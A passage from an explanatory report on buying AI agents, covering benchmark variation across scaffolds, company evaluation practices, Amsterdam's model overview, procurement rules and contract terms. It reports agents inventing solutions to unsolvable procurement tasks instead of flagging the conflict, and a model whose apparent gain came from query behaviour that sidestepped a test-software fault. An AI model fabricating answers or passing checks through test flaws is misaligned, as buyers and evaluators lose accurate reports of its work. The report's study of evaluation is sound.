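The scaffold changed the order of some models. Gemini 3 Pro beat GPT-5.2 by 11 points in Claude Code but lost to it by 5 in GitHub Copilot. But Opus 4.6 came first in every scaffold that ran more than one model, so a buyer who wanted the strongest model could have chosen it without knowing which scaffold to use.

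Scores also varied a lot between fields:

| Field | Tasks | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology research | 11 | 62.0 | 76.4 |
| Procurement and operations | 23 | 61.7 | 88.1 |
| Software engineering | 11 | 56.3 | 71.0 |
| Finance and investment | 22 | 55.8 | 70.4 |
| Healthcare and life sciences | 16 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
| Human resources | 11 | 30.0 | 38.9 |

A company that wanted help with recruitment would learn little from the overall score. A buyer can easily check for two of the failures in its own test. When a procurement problem had no valid solution, most agents made one up instead of reporting the conflict. Other agents produced reasonable analyses in a format that the company's software couldn't use.

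The differences between the top combinations are less certain than the paper suggests. Lu and colleagues repeated only the best one, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, for a total of three runs. They report a 95% interval of ±1.83 points, but this is one standard deviation of the three results. A 95% interval for the average would be about ±4.5 points, so Opus 4.6 could be equally good in Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot. Claude Code's 11-point lead over Codex with the same model is too large to be explained by variation between runs.

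Opus 4.6 also served as the AI grader, which might have favoured its own answers. Within Claude Code, Opus 4.6 still led clearly on procurement and software engineering, where programs did most of the checking. Lu and colleagues compared the grader with two experts on 1,000 individual judgements. It agreed with the stricter expert on 85.0% and with the more lenient one on 89.7%, while the experts agreed with each other on 84.7%. Patel and colleagues report weaker agreement for PHMForge, where the AI grader's agreement score was 0.61 and the human experts' scores with one another ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. How far a buyer can trust an AI grader evidently depends on the task.

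Lu and colleagues also estimate what each agent's work is worth by multiplying its scores by the cost of human labour in each field. By this measure, Claude Code with Gemini 3 Pro is slightly more valuable than Codex with Opus 4.6 despite a lower average score, because it did better in finance and software. Weighting results by the buyer's own mix of work is a good idea. But a report that earns 55% of the available points doesn't necessarily save 55% of the labour, and may save none if an analyst has to start again.

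### How companies test, and whether it changes their choices

Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 AI product companies linked to one start-up accelerator, out of 50 they invited. Seventeen (63%) had low confidence that a new model or prompt was better than the old one. Two had no confidence, and seven had high confidence. Even in a random sample of 27, a result of 63% would be compatible with a true share between about 44% and 78%.

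Seven of the companies had no explicit criteria for judging their product, and nine inspected a small set of examples by hand. Only three had a structured set of automated tests, while six used A/B tests. In 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Similarly, Pan and colleagues found that 75% of the teams they interviewed had no benchmark set of their own. Lu and colleagues associate confidence with having an established evaluation system, but they don't report how companies' answers about the two overlap.

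Larger companies describe more thorough testing. GitHub judges Copilot models on automated tests, trials before release and live use, according to its article *The road to better completions*. According to GitHub's *Measuring what matters*, it also runs automated tests, across several models, on the descriptions agents rely on to use its tools, so that it can catch faults before users see them. Anthropic reports that Claude Code began with feedback from employees and users, and that formal tests came later. Bolt, which makes an app-building agent, took three months to create a testing system for a product that was already widely used.

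Relying on an automated score without reading the runs behind it can lead to the wrong conclusion. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how an Anthropic employee, Buleandra, measured a large improvement in a newer model and was about to report it to the company's researchers. Buleandra then read the runs and found that the model tended to limit the number of results in its database queries, which happened to avoid a fault in the test software. Once Buleandra fixed the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. Arize sells evaluation software, so it has a reason to publish such stories.

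Evidence that companies which test end up with better agents is much harder to find. Anthropic claims that teams with good tests can adopt a new model in days, while others need weeks, but it gives no data and benefits when customers upgrade quickly. No published study seems to compare buyers who tested with buyers who followed a ranking. A company could gather some evidence itself by writing down which agent it would have bought on rank alone, then running that agent for a month alongside the one its test selected.

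## Which purchasing rules reduce uncritical reliance on rankings?

The most promising rules require buyers to test candidates on their own work and let them repeat the test when the product changes. US federal agencies now have to do much of this. But nobody seems to have measured whether such rules change which model an organisation buys. The closest evidence, from laboratory experiments and credit ratings, is only moderately encouraging.

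### Amsterdam's alternative to a single rank

The City of Amsterdam has tried to change what its staff see when they compare models. The project team interviewed 18 people across the city's organisation, including data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers (Samson, Gornishka and colleagues, *From Values to Benchmarks*, 2026). Even the technical staff found existing leaderboards hard to use and did not know benchmarks such as MMLU. Interviewees said raw scores would make them more inclined to pick the highest-scoring model and overlook others that might work equally well in practice and suit the city's other values better.

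This evidence is more direct than the Waterloo interviews because it links difficulty interpreting scores to following them. But the staff were predicting their own behaviour, and nobody observed their choices.

An advisory board of nine city experts helped decide what to measure. Seven of them rated ten values from 1 to 5. Six gave inclusion the top mark, while cost averaged only 3.7. Members raised honesty in discussion, though it wasn't on the list, and explained that they could accept a model that fails to answer if it is open about its limits. The team settled on six criteria: factuality, honesty, social bias, energy use, cost, and openness about training data. It also tested models on two common jobs, simplifying official texts and summarising documents.

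The team then ran 31 models in Dutch. To measure honesty, it used 530 prompts that a model cannot properly answer, for example because they contain a false premise or require recent information. The score is the share of prompts on which the model acknowledged the problem. No model led on every criterion, as these results show:

| Model | Factuality (1–5) | Honesty (1–5) | Honesty score | Cost per 1,000 prompts |
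|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 1 | 0.14 | $0.87 |
| Mistral Medium 2505 | 4 | 2 | 0.21 | $0.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 2 | 0.21 | $0.46 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | $1.55 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 3 | 3 | 0.41 | $0.15 |

A buyer who saw only the factuality scores would pick GPT-5, which led with 0.76 but also had the lowest honesty score of any model. The test conditions may explain part of this, because the team turned reasoning off or set it as low as each model allowed. GPT-5 might do better at the reasoning setting a department would use.

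The city's public overview has no overall score. It shows factuality and honesty as ratings from 1 to 5, and cost and energy use as amounts. Four icons show bias by age, origin, disability and gender, in a stronger colour where the bias is larger. A label shows whether the training data is open, described or closed.

Separate ratings let a buyer eliminate some models without deciding how much each criterion matters. Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, did at least as well as DeepSeek R1 Llama 70B on every quality rating and bias score, at about a thirtieth of the cost. Other choices involve trade-offs. GPT-4o is one level above Mistral Small 24B on factuality but costs about ten times as much. Without a composite index, whose weights somebody else would have chosen, Amsterdam's staff have to decide for themselves whether the higher rating is worth the price.

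The five levels also hide small differences. GPT-5's factuality score of 0.76 and Mistral Large 3's 0.71 both get a 4. That is sensible, because the score is based on about 300 questions and a five-point gap could easily be luck. But two models with nearly identical scores get different ratings if a boundary falls between them.

It is harder to say whose values the overview should reflect. The team surveyed 429 users of the city's internal chatbot, who put quality and factuality first by a large margin and cared much less about inclusion and sustainability than the board did. The team used the survey mainly to check that it hadn't missed anything important.

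Samson and colleagues recommend using the overview to make a shortlist, then testing the shortlisted agents on the task itself. They don't report whether the overview changed anyone's choice. The city could find out by giving two groups of staff the same mock purchase, one with raw scores and one with the overview. If 60% of the first group and 40% of the second picked the top scorer, the test would need about 97 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The city would also need to check which group's choices worked better, since an overview that only discourages people from picking the top scorer could make their choices worse.

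### What public rules require

The main US rule is memorandum M-25-22 from the White House budget office (OMB), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, added its own contract clause for AI in autumn 2026. NIST has drafted voluntary advice on running benchmarks, called AI 800-2. In 2025, the British government published its *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, and a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission updated its model contract clauses for AI.

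| Document | Does it bind? | Does it ask for testing on the buyer's own use? |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | Yes, most federal agencies | Yes, "to the greatest extent practicable" |
| GSA's AI clause | Yes, GSA's buyers and the contractors that sign it | It gives the government the right to test, but no duty |
| GSA's work with CAISI | No | It offers agencies shared facilities for testing |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | No | It advises on automated benchmarks, whoever runs them |
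| UK AI Playbook | No | It advises full testing before deployment and regular checks afterwards |
| EU model clauses | Only if the parties adopt them | The buyer can ask the supplier to test in the buyer's environment |

M-25-22 covers contracts from solicitations issued since 30 September 2025, as well as later renewals. It exempts intelligence agencies, national security systems, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

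OMB's rule on test data addresses the problem of leaked answers. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use data it has defined itself. That data should be inaccessible to the vendor and as similar as possible to what the system will handle in use. The vendor must provide the necessary access and time. An agency may let the vendor run the test instead, but it must then monitor the test closely and, if feasible, get results detailed enough for someone else to verify.

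Agencies can still shortlist products by rank. OMB tells them to do broad market research and look for state-of-the-art products, and M-25-22 doesn't mention leaderboards. But a high rank doesn't satisfy the duty to test the proposals they receive. The word "practicable" weakens that duty, because an agency short of time or staff can easily use it as an excuse not to test. Some useful steps are only recommended, including demonstrations in realistic conditions and periodic checks on whether the system is still worth its cost.

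*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA's clause took effect on 19 October. GSA adopted the clause as a deviation from its regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes formal rulemaking. GSA's purchasing staff must follow such deviations (GSA, 2026). The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model's truthfulness, bias and safety, and suspend the model's use at any time. It applies to AI the government buys, and generally not to tools that contractors use internally.

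Agencies that can't easily set up a trial can use USAi, GSA's shared platform, where staff can try models before they decide what to buy. More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year, as Bordoloi reported in *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies* (2026). NIST announced in *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would support the platform's evaluations. According to ExecutiveGov, CAISI will contribute measurement frameworks that agencies can use to assess AI systems.

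GSA is turning USAi into a paid service and aims to handle acquisition and testing issues for its customers, according to FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?* (2026). This could save a lot of duplicated work, but it risks replacing a public ranking with an official one if agencies simply adopt GSA's results. Agencies that do different work, such as a benefits office and a weather service, need different test cases even if they share a platform.

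NIST's advice is less mature. NIST invited comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, to help make evaluations more valid, transparent and reproducible. Princeton University researchers responded in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) with their findings on how reliably agents behave.

In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published guidance that does not cover tests of agents and refers readers to AI 800-2 for them. It also does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret the results, which are probably the two things a first-time buyer most needs to know.

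### Contract terms that keep a test result valid

A test describes a product as it was when tested. If the shop that wants to automate refunds has tested an agent carefully, its contract should keep that agent in place for as long as possible and let the shop test any replacement.

The contract should specify a dated version of the model and how long the supplier will keep it available. It should also fix the reasoning effort, the host and any fallback model.

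The shop also needs notice of changes. According to Will, GSA's clause gives a contractor seven calendar days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased, weakens safeguards, or makes the model perform worse or less truthfully. If those days run from the change itself, a shop with 20,000 refunds a month could process about 4,600 before hearing of it.

The supplier also has to judge whether performance has worsened. An update that raises average accuracy can still break cases that used to work, so a supplier could honestly believe it has nothing to report. The shop should therefore ask for advance notice of every change to the model, including improvements.

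Notice of a model change is of little use unless the buyer has time to act on it. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers copy the structure of GSA's clause, which combines notice with access to the successor model and tests that the buyer runs. If the shop needs one week to run its test cases, two to adjust its instructions, and one for a shadow run, it needs access to both versions for at least four weeks, and longer if it wants to be able to switch back after the change.

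OMB encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before the vendor deploys it, or that the vendor restore the old version if it doesn't. The pass mark needs to allow for sampling error. Suppose the old version handles 95% of refunds correctly, and the contract requires its successor to get at least 95% of 200 test cases right. An equally accurate successor would fail about 42% of the time.

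With a pass mark of 92%, a successor as good as the agent it replaces would fail less than 3% of the time. A clearly worse one, with a true success rate of 88%, would pass only about 5% of the time. These figures assume that the test cases are independent. Serious errors, such as paying the wrong person, need a separate, stricter rule.

A supplier that quotes a leaderboard score should state the model version, effort setting, scaffold, limits, fallback model, number of attempts and test date behind it. A score measured at maximum effort is of little use to a buyer of the low setting, so ideally the supplier should also provide a score for the configuration it is selling. OMB requires contracts to describe the vendor's testing procedures and prohibits terms that stop an agency from sharing the results internally. An agency may still have to ask separately about a score that someone other than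 the vendor measured.

Finally, exit terms make a wrong choice less expensive. OMB requires terms that protect agencies from dependence on one vendor, such as portable data, knowledge transfer and transparent pricing. The shop should make sure it can keep its instructions, test cases and records of the agent's decisions, so that it can run the same test on a rival and switch within weeks.

Exit terms can also favour the supplier. When the government ends a contract because of the contractor's failure, GSA's clause limits the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs to 25% of the order's value. On a $100,000 order, the government would have to cover any decommissioning costs above $25,000.

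Most private buyers can't demand all of this. Zava warns them not to assume they have GSA's bargaining power, and a small shop will usually have to accept a supplier's standard terms. It can still choose a dated version, keep its test cases, and prefer suppliers that publish long notice periods. Keeping a tested second agent ready to take over would also make it less dependent on the contract.

### Better leaderboards

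Leaderboards could also discourage overconfident choices themselves. Xu and colleagues propose that operators publish corrected scores, rank intervals and tiers beside the raw order.

Grouping agents into tiers would be a clear improvement on a bare list, but buyers can end up treating tiers like ranks. A company that considered only the top tier would exclude the first agent below it, which may be practically as good as the last one inside. Since the size of a tier depends heavily on the method, operators should explain how they drew the boundary, and buyers shouldn't use it as a strict cutoff.

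NIST has also published AI 800-3, a statistical approach for people who buy or evaluate AI. NIST tested it on the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. More precise uncertainty ranges would be useful at the top of a leaderboard, where the gaps between scores are smallest.

The eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed wanted more practical information. Seven asked for costs, five wanted results by task instead of one overall score, and four wanted to know who votes in arenas. One, who was seeing a leaderboard for the first time, suggested a manual on how to read it.

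Results by task are probably the most useful of these to the shop, because it could ignore the coding and physics scores and look only at tasks that resemble handling refunds. But a score from a category with 50 tasks has a standard error about three times as large as one from a benchmark with 500, so a buyer who looks at narrow categories needs uncertainty ranges even more. A leaderboard with many categories also lets nearly every developer rank first in something and advertise it.

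Private test questions make it harder for developers to gain from leaked answers, but the score is still an average over tasks that aren't the buyer's own. NIST has started a programme that tests models on unseen data, beginning with models that process images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Little evidence supports any of these changes yet. Sadeghi and colleagues leave controlled experiments on their participants' suggestions to future work. Artificial Analysis already publishes costs, and developers often choose cheaper models, but they might do so even without those listings because they see the price when they pay.

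### What has been shown to work

Psychologists call a similar problem automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without checking it. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave participants a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Participants made fewer errors from trusting the aid when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions.

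This suggests that it matters what a manager is held accountable for. A manager who must answer for wrong refunds has more reason to check how the agent handles refunds than one who only has to show that the purchase followed a respected process. But the experiment may not predict how managers buy agents, because its participants made quick decisions in a simulator, while a purchase involves months of work, several people and office politics.

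A second experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, for example by asking for their own decision first. These designs reduced overreliance more than simply explaining the suggestion did, though they didn't eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so staff may resist a similar purchasing rule or find ways around it.

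An organisation could copy this idea by having staff grade the candidates' work without seeing the models' names, and write down their preferred choice before anyone looks at a leaderboard. If a different model ranked higher, they would have to explain why their trial should or shouldn't outweigh the ranking. Nobody seems to have tested this in purchasing, but it would add almost no work or expense to a trial already under way.

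The best example of an industry-wide attempt to reduce reliance on rankings involves credit ratings. Many highly rated mortgage securities failed in the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act told US agencies to remove references to credit ratings from their regulations and use other standards of creditworthiness. The same year, the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, urged banks and investors to make their own assessments. Its 2014 review found uneven progress across countries and sectors. *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* (Baghai, Becker and Pitschner, 2024) examined the investment rules of bond funds and found that ratings were still widely used. Regulators therefore seem to have reduced their reliance on ratings more than investors did, although no single figure measures the change. Investors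 still needed an inexpensive, shared way to judge thousands of bonds, and many had no better alternative. Buyers of AI agents would be in the same position if a rule told them to ignore leaderboards but gave them no time, data or staff to run a test.
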